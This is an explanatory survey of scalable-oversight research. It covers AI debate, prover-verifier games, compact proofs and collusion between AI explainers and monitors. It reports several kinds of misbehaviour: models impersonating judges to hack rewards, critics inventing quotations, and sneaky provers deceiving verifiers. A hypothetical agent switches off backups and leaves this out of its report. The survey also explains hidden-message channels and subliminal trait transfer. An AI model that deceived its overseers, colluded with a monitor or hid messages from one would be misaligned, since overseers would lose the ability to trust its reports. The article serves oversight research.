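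*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters and both people and weaker models as judges. The model judges started near chance because they couldn't see the story they were being asked about. Debate made both kinds of judge more accurate, and optimising the debaters to be persuasive raised accuracy further. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) found the same pattern with debating strategies evolved to win more often.

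However, consultancy can be an unfairly weak comparison. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge in one earlier study agreed with a lone consultant about 90% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) therefore used a calibrated judge, and stronger debaters still led to better verdicts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the gain from training was about 4%.

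*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer directly. It could even lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Much of the benefit seen in earlier tests may therefore have come from debaters finding evidence for the judge, which helps with long documents but is less useful when the reasoning is difficult.

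### Newer judges that can see the whole problem

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps when nothing is hidden. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The judge was scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, as balanced accuracy does.

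| Debater and judge | Change in macro-F1 compared with consultancy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the judge approved fewer incorrect solutions and rejected about the same share of correct ones. But in the refund example, explanations made the judge approve more solutions, both correct and incorrect.

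In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections as if they were testimony. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from the effect of the models' general ability. They suggest that developers measure both conditions before relying on a critic.

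A single critique provided most of the benefit, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. The critic could agree with the solution, so the experiment is better evidence for the value of an independent check than for the value of a committed opponent.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend opposing positions on little-known facts in science and technology, in three turns of at most 100 words each. The judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate.

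| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The people improved most but were still right much less often than most of the models. The models' training data probably included many of the facts, so a debate gave them little new information and could still lead them to change a correct answer to a wrong one. Gemma's accuracy was no better than chance after it read arguments by a far stronger model.

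The researchers also instructed some AI judges to start from a false belief about the topic. After the debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. An overseer therefore can't assume that an opponent's arguments will correct a judge's false belief.

Adding more judges did not reliably help. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three, and forcing three copies of Claude to agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% when the seven judges were a mix of models. Carro and colleagues also gave these judges different personas, so the variety of models may not explain the whole improvement.

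### Training debaters against a weaker judge

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method, and its effects may only appear once models have learned to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model related to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, rewarded it based on whether it judged each final answer to be correct. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

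Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or another participant. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions, and the judge read the criticism before deciding.

The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. More usefully, accuracy with debate stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

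The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early experiments without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Even then, the critic almost stopped conceding that a solution was right, because the reward outweighed its instructions to confirm correct ones.

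When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. A text search could have exposed the fake quotations. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, though both sides resorted to capital letters and accusations. The solver became more accurate, but the debate text was not a trustworthy explanation.

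It is unclear how much training the critic needs. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated training by generating many solutions and criticisms and selecting those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but optimising the critic brought no significant further gain. However, in preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not learn alongside the solver gave little or no benefit. Arcadia's main experiments used only 28 questions and much less optimisation than full training, so the solver may never have learned to beat a fixed critic.

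### Obfuscated arguments

An explanation can meet all the requirements above and still defeat an honest opponent. In their debates about physics problems, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 clear, separate steps, all necessary, and exactly one is false. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the error is. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. The honest debater can say only that each step has about a 0.1% chance of being false. A dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument of the same length, so the judge can't tell the flawed argument from the sound one.

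A debater can build such an argument without knowing where the error is. It picks a subclaim that would probably be true if its answer were right, and would have about an even chance of being true if its answer were wrong. It argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, it has either reached something true or accumulated enough plausible false claims to support almost anything.

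Writing everything out for the judge is often impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation that is short for an AI may become far too long when broken into steps that a person can check. Debates therefore explore only one path and depend on the opponent to choose the right one. The PSPACE proof avoids the problem of choosing a path by assuming unlimited computing power, which would let the opponent search every step.

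### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the error. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a probability it says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches something the judge can check. If neither side can locate a mistake, the estimator wins.

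A simplified version of an example from Barnes and Christiano shows the difference. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. Mathematicians can prove that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest prover denies this by claiming that no factor lies below some number X and that none lies between X and the square root of RSA-2048. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent would need an enormous calculation to find out which.

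In prover-estimator debate, the opponent, called the estimator, can give each of the two claims a probability of 50% if X makes them equally likely. The prover needs both claims to be true, so it has to show that one of the estimates is too low. But the prover doesn't know where the factor is either. If it picks a claim at random, that claim will be true half the time, as the estimator said, so the prover gains nothing on average.

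The researchers prove that an honest prover can win if it has a suitable way to break down the problem, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover. The estimator needs only somewhat more computation than the prover. The main results cover questions where the correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that a verifier can check with the help of human judgement. The estimator must also adapt its strategy to the prover's.

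The most restrictive assumption is stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not change the conclusion. An argument with 100 necessary, independent steps is unstable. If each step is 99.9% likely to be true, the whole argument has a 90% chance of being sound, but at 99% per step the chance is only 37%. An argument that rests on many overlapping tests of a piece of software is more stable, because doubts about one test matter less.

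If the prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects its claim even when the claim is true, because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition to use the probability of each subclaim on its own, not its probability given the others.

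The proofs don't establish that models will learn these strategies. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights to play the game on reading-comprehension questions. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-weight model, the subclaims drifted from the original question and the estimates remained near 50%.

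Guan and Hou conclude that training did not produce the strategies the game's incentives were meant to encourage, and that model size alone doesn't explain the failure. Their evidence about size is weak because even the largest model was small by current standards and trained for only 120 rounds. They also kept the debates short and did not include deliberately obfuscated arguments, so the experiment did not test whether the protocol serves its main purpose.

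## Explanations that a weaker model or a proof checker can verify

A debate judge relies on an opponent to find the flaw in an argument. Some explanations need no opponent, because the reader can check them directly. An explanation is checkable if a reader much weaker than the explainer can accept it when it is correct and reject it when it isn't. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, split this property into two conditions:

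- **Completeness:** the explainer gives correct answers, and the reader accepts its explanations of them.
- **Soundness:** the reader rejects every explanation of an incorrect answer, including those written to deceive it.

A reader can be complete without being sound by accepting everything, or sound without being complete by rejecting everything. No trained model meets either condition perfectly, so researchers measure how often the reader accepts correct solutions and how often it accepts deceptive ones. Kim and Lee (2026) argue in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that completeness should cover only the explainer's correct answers. A model can get some problems wrong and still explain the others in a way that a weak reader can check.

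### A proof that programs could check before people could read it

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) points out that Alpöge published no paper, only a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A person reading one line of the Lean code per second without a break would need more than six months to finish.

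The checks took about a day. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. The checkers worked on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files couldn't have interfered. An overseer would need to take the same precaution with an explainer it doesn't trust.

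A proof can also be invalid because it assumes its own conclusion. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ruled this out by listing the theorems' assumptions, which were only Lean's three standard axioms.

Making the Lean proof understandable to people is taking longer. Rubinstein used several AI systems to help write a guide for human readers, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November but still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. Lean could fully check the proof while people were still working out how to read it. The reverse is also common, as when a clear one-page argument rests on a claim that its reader can't test.

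### Why the verifier has to commit first

Most explanations are in ordinary prose, which no proof checker can read. Researchers can instead train a small model to check them and a larger one to write explanations that pass. They call the larger model the prover and the smaller one the verifier.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of training for yes-or-no questions. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, and the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers yes, even if the correct answer is no. Their rewards therefore align when the correct answer is yes and conflict when it is no.

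The result depends on who chooses a strategy first. If the prover chooses first, the verifier can adapt to any pattern in its messages, including patterns that reveal when the answer is no, so the prover does best by sending uninformative messages. If the verifier must commit to a rule before it sees the question, it does best with a rule that only genuine evidence can satisfy, and the prover does best by supplying that evidence whenever it exists. Anil and colleagues prove that the stable outcomes of this version are exactly the complete and sound ones, provided a suitable rule exists.

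In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares contained a blue plus sign, but it could look at only part of the grid. The prover learned to send the plus sign's coordinates. When there was no blue plus sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch, and the verifier looked there and answered no.

The researchers then froze the verifier and trained the prover further to fool it. The verifier's score for avoiding false acceptances stayed perfect, and fell only to 0.99 when they optimised the messages directly. Another verifier, trained with a prover that always cooperated, scored 0. Good accuracy with a cooperative explainer is therefore no evidence that a verifier will avoid false acceptances.

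### A helpful prover, a sneaky prover and a small verifier

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, applied the idea to language models and school mathematics problems with known answers. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier in their main experiment had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Each round had three steps:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using a mixture of solutions from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
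2. The prover trains by reinforcement learning in two roles, which its prompt assigns. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

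A trick that works in one round usually fails in the next, because the verifier has seen examples of it. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution contained an arithmetic error, giving 9 times 5 as 36. A later one had correct arithmetic but misstated Shawna's age as five times Aliya's, which made the father 75.

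Sneaky solutions are nearly always wrong, so the verifier can recognise the sneaky role's writing style instead of checking the mathematics. This happened with a reward that gave priority to whether each solution was correct or incorrect, as its role required, and a very small classifier could tell the two roles apart throughout training. The researchers got better results when they gave a flat penalty to any solution that the verifier scored below average. The two styles then became hard to distinguish by the last round.

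Results also varied with the size of the verifier. With a verifier 10,000 times smaller than the prover, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense about "useful notations". A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily. The researchers did not tune every set-up equally, so they can't be sure size was the cause.

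### The effect on people and the cost in accuracy

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) tested whether explanations written for a small model also suited people. Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgments. When OpenAI trained the prover, the model that writes the solutions, only to get correct answers, its solutions grew long and eventually became largely unintelligible. The contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on the original model's.

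After several rounds of the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the original model's. However, the prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as that of a model trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee put their final accuracies at about 60% and 80%, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax.

People also found later sneaky solutions harder to catch, but the evidence is weak. It comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have become tired or more skilled. The whole study used one set of fairly easy problems, and the training required an answer key, so it doesn't show that a small verifier can teach a model to explain things that nobody knows how to grade.

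### Separating the solution from its explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that part of the tax arose because the prover had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. To test a remedy, Kim and Lee trained a solver for accuracy alone, froze it, and then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions for a verifier without changing the answers.

| Model | Accuracy on school mathematics |
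|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for accuracy | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. Since the solver was wrong on 43% of problems, the translator often had to present a wrong answer. The reward discouraged it from making those answers convincing to the verifier.

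This evidence is promising but limited. The solver was Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, an old and weak model, and the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain some of its poor score. Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and more structured but did not test them on people. The translation also may not reflect how the solver reached its answer, so this method could make an explanation easier to check but less faithful.

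Researchers have also tried replacing the trained verifier with a fixed procedure. *Self-Proving Models* (2025) trained a model to convince a hand-written verifier, which checks each answer as the model produces it. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains, the fixed verifier must be sound against every possible prover, and only the model's success at convincing it is averaged over a set of problems. For a trained verifier, soundness itself is an estimate based on the attacks that researchers have tried. A fixed procedure is therefore safer, but someone must know how to write one for the task.

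### Compact proofs of how well a network performs

A checker can also test an explanation of a neural network. Anyone can prove how accurate a network is by running it on every possible input, but this becomes impractical as the number of possible inputs grows. Someone who understands how the network works should be able to prove nearly as much with less calculation.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 tiny networks trained to pick the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million such lists. The researchers found that the attention a number gets grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each unit increase in its size, and that the networks then copy the number that gets the most attention.

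Each proof has two parts. A mathematical argument shows that a program C, given the weights of any network M of this design, returns a figure no higher than its true accuracy:

C(M) ≤ accuracy of M

A record of running C on a given network then proves a minimum accuracy for that network. The researchers measured the proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in this record.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proven minimum accuracy |
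|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on every list | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Uses the network's division into separate paths | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also uses how attention depends on a number's size | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The 34-million-step proof saves work by checking simpler lists. For the list 12, 40, 7, 23, the simpler lists use only those numbers, keep 40 as the largest and 23 as the last, and include at most one other value, as in 12, 40, 12, 23. The researchers show that if the network gets all of these right, it must also get the original list right. This cuts the work about four-million-fold and lowers the proven accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. The next saving cuts the work only about 16-fold and lowers the proven accuracy by 25 points.

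The shortest proofs give lower minimums because they assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. If an explanation treats a small component as irrelevant, the program has to assume that the component does as much damage as possible. Among proofs of the same length, those for networks that matched the explanation more closely tended to give higher minimums. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to score the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a network's mechanism.

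The score also depends on the proof writer's skill. One algebraic trick for adding two quantities raised the average minimum from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of calculation. An overseer that sees a low minimum can't tell whether the explanation is poor or the proof is clumsy.

### Attempts to scale compact proofs

Gross and colleagues wrote their proof strategies by hand for one simple task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a general recipe that starts from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers of a network with a single set of features. The recipe tracks how far the crosscoder's description may have drifted from the real activations:

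error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error at this layer

K is the largest factor by which the layer can amplify a difference in its input. If K is 2 for each of ten layers, an error of 0.01 could grow to about 10, even before counting new errors. In a real network, small errors may largely cancel out, but the proof can't rely on this unless someone explains why they do. Gross and colleagues had run into the same problem in their tiny networks.

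The researchers tried the recipe on a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. The errors were too large for the method to prove anything useful about the whole model, although it did give meaningful bounds within single layers. Much of the error comes from features that affect the same neuron at once. Penalising this during training raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but also increased reconstruction error by 20%. This makes each layer easier to analyse, but a guarantee is still not possible for even a small language model.

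### Heuristic explanations and surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the compact proofs work, hopes to avoid this obstacle by giving up certainty. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes explanations that are mathematical, like proofs, but support an estimate instead of a guarantee. By default, the estimate treats quantities as unrelated until an argument shows a connection, so small errors tend to cancel instead of adding up in the worst possible way.

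For example, suppose a program must estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no further information, it assigns each digit an expected value of 4.5, so its estimate is 20 × 4.5, or 90. An argument that the first digit is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5, or 90.5. A second argument, that the next digit is 4, brings it back to 90.

Such a program can check each argument and still reach a bad estimate. An explainer that reveals only the high digits will push the estimate up without stating anything false. A proof checker doesn't have this weakness, because adding true statements can't make a false theorem provable.

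ARC's measure of quality, surprise accounting, counts surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains once the explanation is known

In ARC's worked example, a small logic circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. If each output were a coin flip, this would amount to 256 bits of surprise. An explanation of how the circuit's parts fit together reduces the total to 23 bits. Listing the outputs would leave nothing unexplained, but the list would take 256 bits, so the total would not fall.

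ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a shift to the more concrete goal of predicting a network's outputs better than random testing can. This matters most for rare failures. If a model misbehaves on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing the failure. The talk *Low probability estimation* sets out the underlying conjecture that a method using a network's structure can always estimate a quantity at least as well as random sampling.

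In 2026, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported that ARC's method estimated the average output of one simple type of network more accurately than sampling, without running the network. But these networks had random weights, and ARC expects trained ones to be much harder. ARC's public contest to improve the method, with at least $100,000 in prizes, also uses random networks. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls the wider plan to detect misalignment this way "an ambitious bet".

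### What a checker leaves open

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the theorem as written, but someone still has to decide whether that theorem expresses what people care about. For the Riemann hypothesis, Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the roughly twenty lines of Lean that a person has to read. The main statement is that if the zeta function ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is ½.

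A small omission can make the formal statement false. Leaving out the exception for negative even numbers would do so, because ζ(−2) = 0. The exception for 1 is there because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. The zeta function has no value at 1, so the library assigns it one, about −0.977. David Loeffler, who wrote the formal definition with Michael Stoll, left out this exception at first, and two other mathematicians noticed. If the assigned value had been 0, the original statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis.

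Experts had examined this definition before Alpöge released his proof. The Lean community also put the statement in a separate file and used two tools to confirm that his theorem matched it exactly. The people relying on the proof had therefore settled, independently of the explainer, what it should prove. An overseer can do the same for a requirement such as "this program never writes outside its own folder".

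Nobody has a comparable formal statement of "this agent does not deceive its user". Gross and colleagues' method works for any property that someone can specify formally, but they used it only to prove results about average accuracy on randomly chosen lists. Suppose a similar proof showed that a medical model gives the right dose in at least 99.9% of cases. The errors could all be fatal overdoses, and the proof would not apply if real patients differed from the cases it covered.

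The answer key in a prover-verifier game also only partly specifies what makes a solution correct. Kirchner and colleagues' grader checked only the final number, so it would accept a solution in which two errors cancelled out to give the right answer. A verifier trained on those labels would learn to accept such reasoning, even though a person checking each step would reject it.

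## Collusion and hidden messages between explainer and reader

A proof checker applies fixed rules, so it can't collude with whoever wrote the proof. A language model that reads explanations might collude with the explainer, especially if it is a copy of the explainer or is trained alongside it. The two can then fail together, and testing each separately may not reveal the problem.

### Three kinds of joint failure

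Suppose an AI agent looks after a company's servers, and a monitor built from the same model reads its reports. During an upgrade, the agent breaks company rules by switching off the nightly backups. Its report doesn't mention the backups, and nobody at the company finds out.

The monitor could deliberately collude with the agent. It would work out what happened but not report it, because staying silent serves a goal they share.

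Joint training could also have produced a private code, even if neither model intended to hide anything. Suppose the company rewarded both models whenever the monitor correctly predicted the servers' condition from a report. The agent may have started writing "completed" when the backups were on and "finished" when they were off. The monitor would learn the difference and predict well, but a person reading the same reports would see nothing unusual.

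The two models may instead be too alike. They can then make correlated errors. For example, if both wrongly believe that the hosting company makes its own backups, neither sees a problem. Leniency is a related failure, in which the monitor notices the change but judges it too mildly because it treats the agent's action as its own.

An overseer can tell these failures apart by changing one thing at a time.

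| Failure | What the overseer changes | Result that points to this failure |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate collusion | Presents the same report as the work of an unrelated model | The monitor now raises the alarm |
| Private code | Has an unrelated model reword the report | The monitor's predictions get worse, although the meaning is the same |
| Correlated error | Asks a fresh copy of the model about the backups, with no report to read | The copy makes the same mistake |
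| Leniency | Moves the same action into a new conversation | The monitor judges it more harshly |

Collusion and leniency are the easiest to confuse, because both make a monitor judge its own model too favorably. Harmless tasks help separate them, since a shared goal gives a monitor no reason to defend a wrong answer in a chemistry quiz. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found leniency even on harmless tasks, with models raising their ratings of whichever multiple-choice option they had picked. The researchers conclude that a failure that looks like collusion may not be good evidence of it.

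### What deliberate collusion would require

Researchers have worried for several years that a misaligned model might decline to report another copy of itself. For this to happen, four conditions would have to hold at once, and there are reasons to doubt each.

To collude, the explainer and reader need a shared interest in deceiving the overseer. If they are copies of the same model, they have identical weights, so a lasting goal in one would also be present in the other. But copies can still pursue opposite ends in different roles. In Kenton and colleagues' debate training, for example, one model learned both to write solutions and to attack them. Copies would collude only if a shared goal was strong enough to outweigh the rewards for their roles.

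To collude, the explainer and reader also need a channel, and the explanation provides one. If a report has ten places where either of two synonyms would fit, the choice of words can encode any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, messages without changing the report's meaning. Agreeing on what the messages mean is harder. Two models that have never trained together would have to arrive at the same convention independently. Copies of the same model have the best chance of doing so, but a convention that is obvious to both of them may also be obvious to a third copy working for the overseer.

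The monitor must then recognise its partner. Khullar and colleagues review research which found that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing. But a monitor that recognises its partner won't necessarily favour it. When Khullar and colleagues told a monitor outright that it had written a piece of insecure code, the average rating on a ten-point scale was typically within half a point of the rating for code by another model. An overseer can also forge the signs of authorship, so a monitor can't be sure that an apparent partner is real.

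Finally, collusion requires a low risk of exposure. An overseer can plant fake invitations to collude and check whether the monitor reports them. A model that can't distinguish tests from real use would have to treat every invitation as a possible trap. If Claude Mythos 5.2 is as suspicious in real use as it was in AISI's tests, it would have trouble telling when it could collude safely.

In a 2025 experiment, an overseer model failed to detect models instructed to collude on feature labels. Because the instructions gave the models a shared goal, the result doesn't show whether models would collude unprompted.

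### A reporter that helps a second AI

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, published by the Alignment Research Center in December 2021, described a problem that gave rise to an early form of the worry. An AI guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show after each plan it considers. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing picture in front of the camera. The predicted video would look fine, even though the AI may have worked out that the diamond would be gone.

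The developers therefore train a reporter, which reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They want a direct translator, which gives the answer implied by the AI's model of the world, but they may get a human simulator, which gives the answer that a person watching the video would give. Both answer correctly on every example that people can label correctly, so ordinary training doesn't distinguish them. Friedl and four co-authors (2026) have since defined the problem formally, using causal diagrams.

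In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes a popular family of proposals that reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, most commonly guessing the first AI's activations. A direct translator's honest answers should help more, because they reveal whether the diamond is gone, while a human simulator's answers reveal only what the video suggests. Natural language autoencoders use a similar arrangement. One prize-winning design, *ELK contest submission*, also makes the predicting AI depend on the reporter's output to make its own predictions.

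The objection is that the reporter can help the second AI without telling people anything. It can encode information in its phrasing, or in a pattern of arbitrary answers to questions that people can't settle. The centre considers such channels "essentially always available", and gave only honourable mentions to proposals that these channels defeated.

Better proposals closed the obvious channels for hidden messages by removing variations in wording or allowing only a few possible answers, and by requiring all the answers to be consistent with one another. Hiding a code in answers that satisfy these rules may take far more computation than answering honestly.

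The centre's harder counterexample gets round these rules. The reporter invents a complete, consistent account of the world that fits everything people can see, and encodes its message in the choice of account. It could use details of the far side of the moon, for example. The overseer can ban irrelevant questions, but the video also doesn't show whether anyone tampered with the camera. The reporter could make the answer to that question part of the code, even though it is the answer the overseer needs most. The centre calls this an additional pessimistic assumption, because nobody knows whether a reporter could find such a code efficiently.

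A footnote in *Eliciting latent knowledge* suggests a possible defence. In complexity theory, a weak verifier that questions two cooperating provers separately can check a much wider class of claims than it can with one prover, or with two that compete. Neither prover knows what the other has been asked, so they would find it extremely hard to invent a consistent false story. This only works if the provers can't communicate, which is one reason for an overseer to keep copies of a model apart.

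### Rewording the explanations of an autoencoder

A private code is an obvious risk in a natural language autoencoder, because the explainer and the reader train together. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by altering the explanations and measuring how much the reconstruction suffered:

loss from rewording = FVE with the original text − FVE with the altered text

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is the autoencoder's reconstruction score. If FVE dropped sharply when an explanation was changed in a way that preserved its meaning, that would suggest the reader had been using something other than the meaning.

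| Change to the explanation | What it would disrupt | Effect on reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | A code in particular words | Small drop |
| Shuffling the bullet points | A code in their order | Small drop |
| Translating into French | A code in English words or spelling | Small drop |
| Removing contradictory claims | Wording and some of the content | Substantial drop |
| Summarising in two or three sentences | Wording and much of the content | Substantial drop |

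The small drops did not grow over training, which is good evidence against a code that depends on English wording or the order of the points. The larger drops may have grown late in training, but the researchers don't treat them as clear evidence of a code. Both changes remove information, so some loss is expected.

The drop from removing contradictions still deserves attention, because contradictory claims might give the reader information that a person reading the text in the ordinary way would miss. In Lek and colleagues' example, a description gave three different wrong names for one performer. A person would dismiss the names as errors, but together they may help the reader narrow down the right one.

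Rewording also can't expose a code in the meaning of the text. If the explainer always swapped "rewarded" and "penalised", as in Denamganaï's proof, a careful paraphrase or French translation would preserve the false statement, and the reader could still reverse the swap. Rewording would fail on the Alignment Research Center's harder counterexample for the same reason.

Averages can hide a rare signal too. A colluding explainer may need to send only one bit, meaning "raise no alarm", in one explanation out of thousands. Losing that bit would barely change an average over all activations.

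### Subliminal learning

Text can also influence a model trained on it in ways that its meaning doesn't reveal. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that mentioned the trait, then trained a student, a copy of the same original model, on the rest. After training, the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often. Misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way.

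Numbers have little meaning to inspect, so *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) repeated the experiment with ordinary sentences. A teacher model that favoured one animal paraphrased 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1. Another model checked the accepted paraphrases and rejected only about 2%.

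Students trained on the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases preferred dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The difference was 11 points for eagles and only 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, with no clear effect for owls.

The researchers then had the teachers paraphrase sentences that insulted their favourite animals, such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies". The teachers still passed on their preferences, by 18 points for dolphins and 13 for eagles. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect, so frequent mentions of the animal can't explain the result.

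These experiments show that the autoencoder tests could miss a hidden signal. Rewording the explanations shows whether the reader can still do its task, but a signal that changes the reader's habits through training may be unrelated to that task. The reconstructor and explainer start as copies of the same model, and the reconstructor trains on the explainer's text at every step. Subliminal learning is best established under these conditions, so the reader could pick up the explainer's traits while the reconstruction score stays steady.

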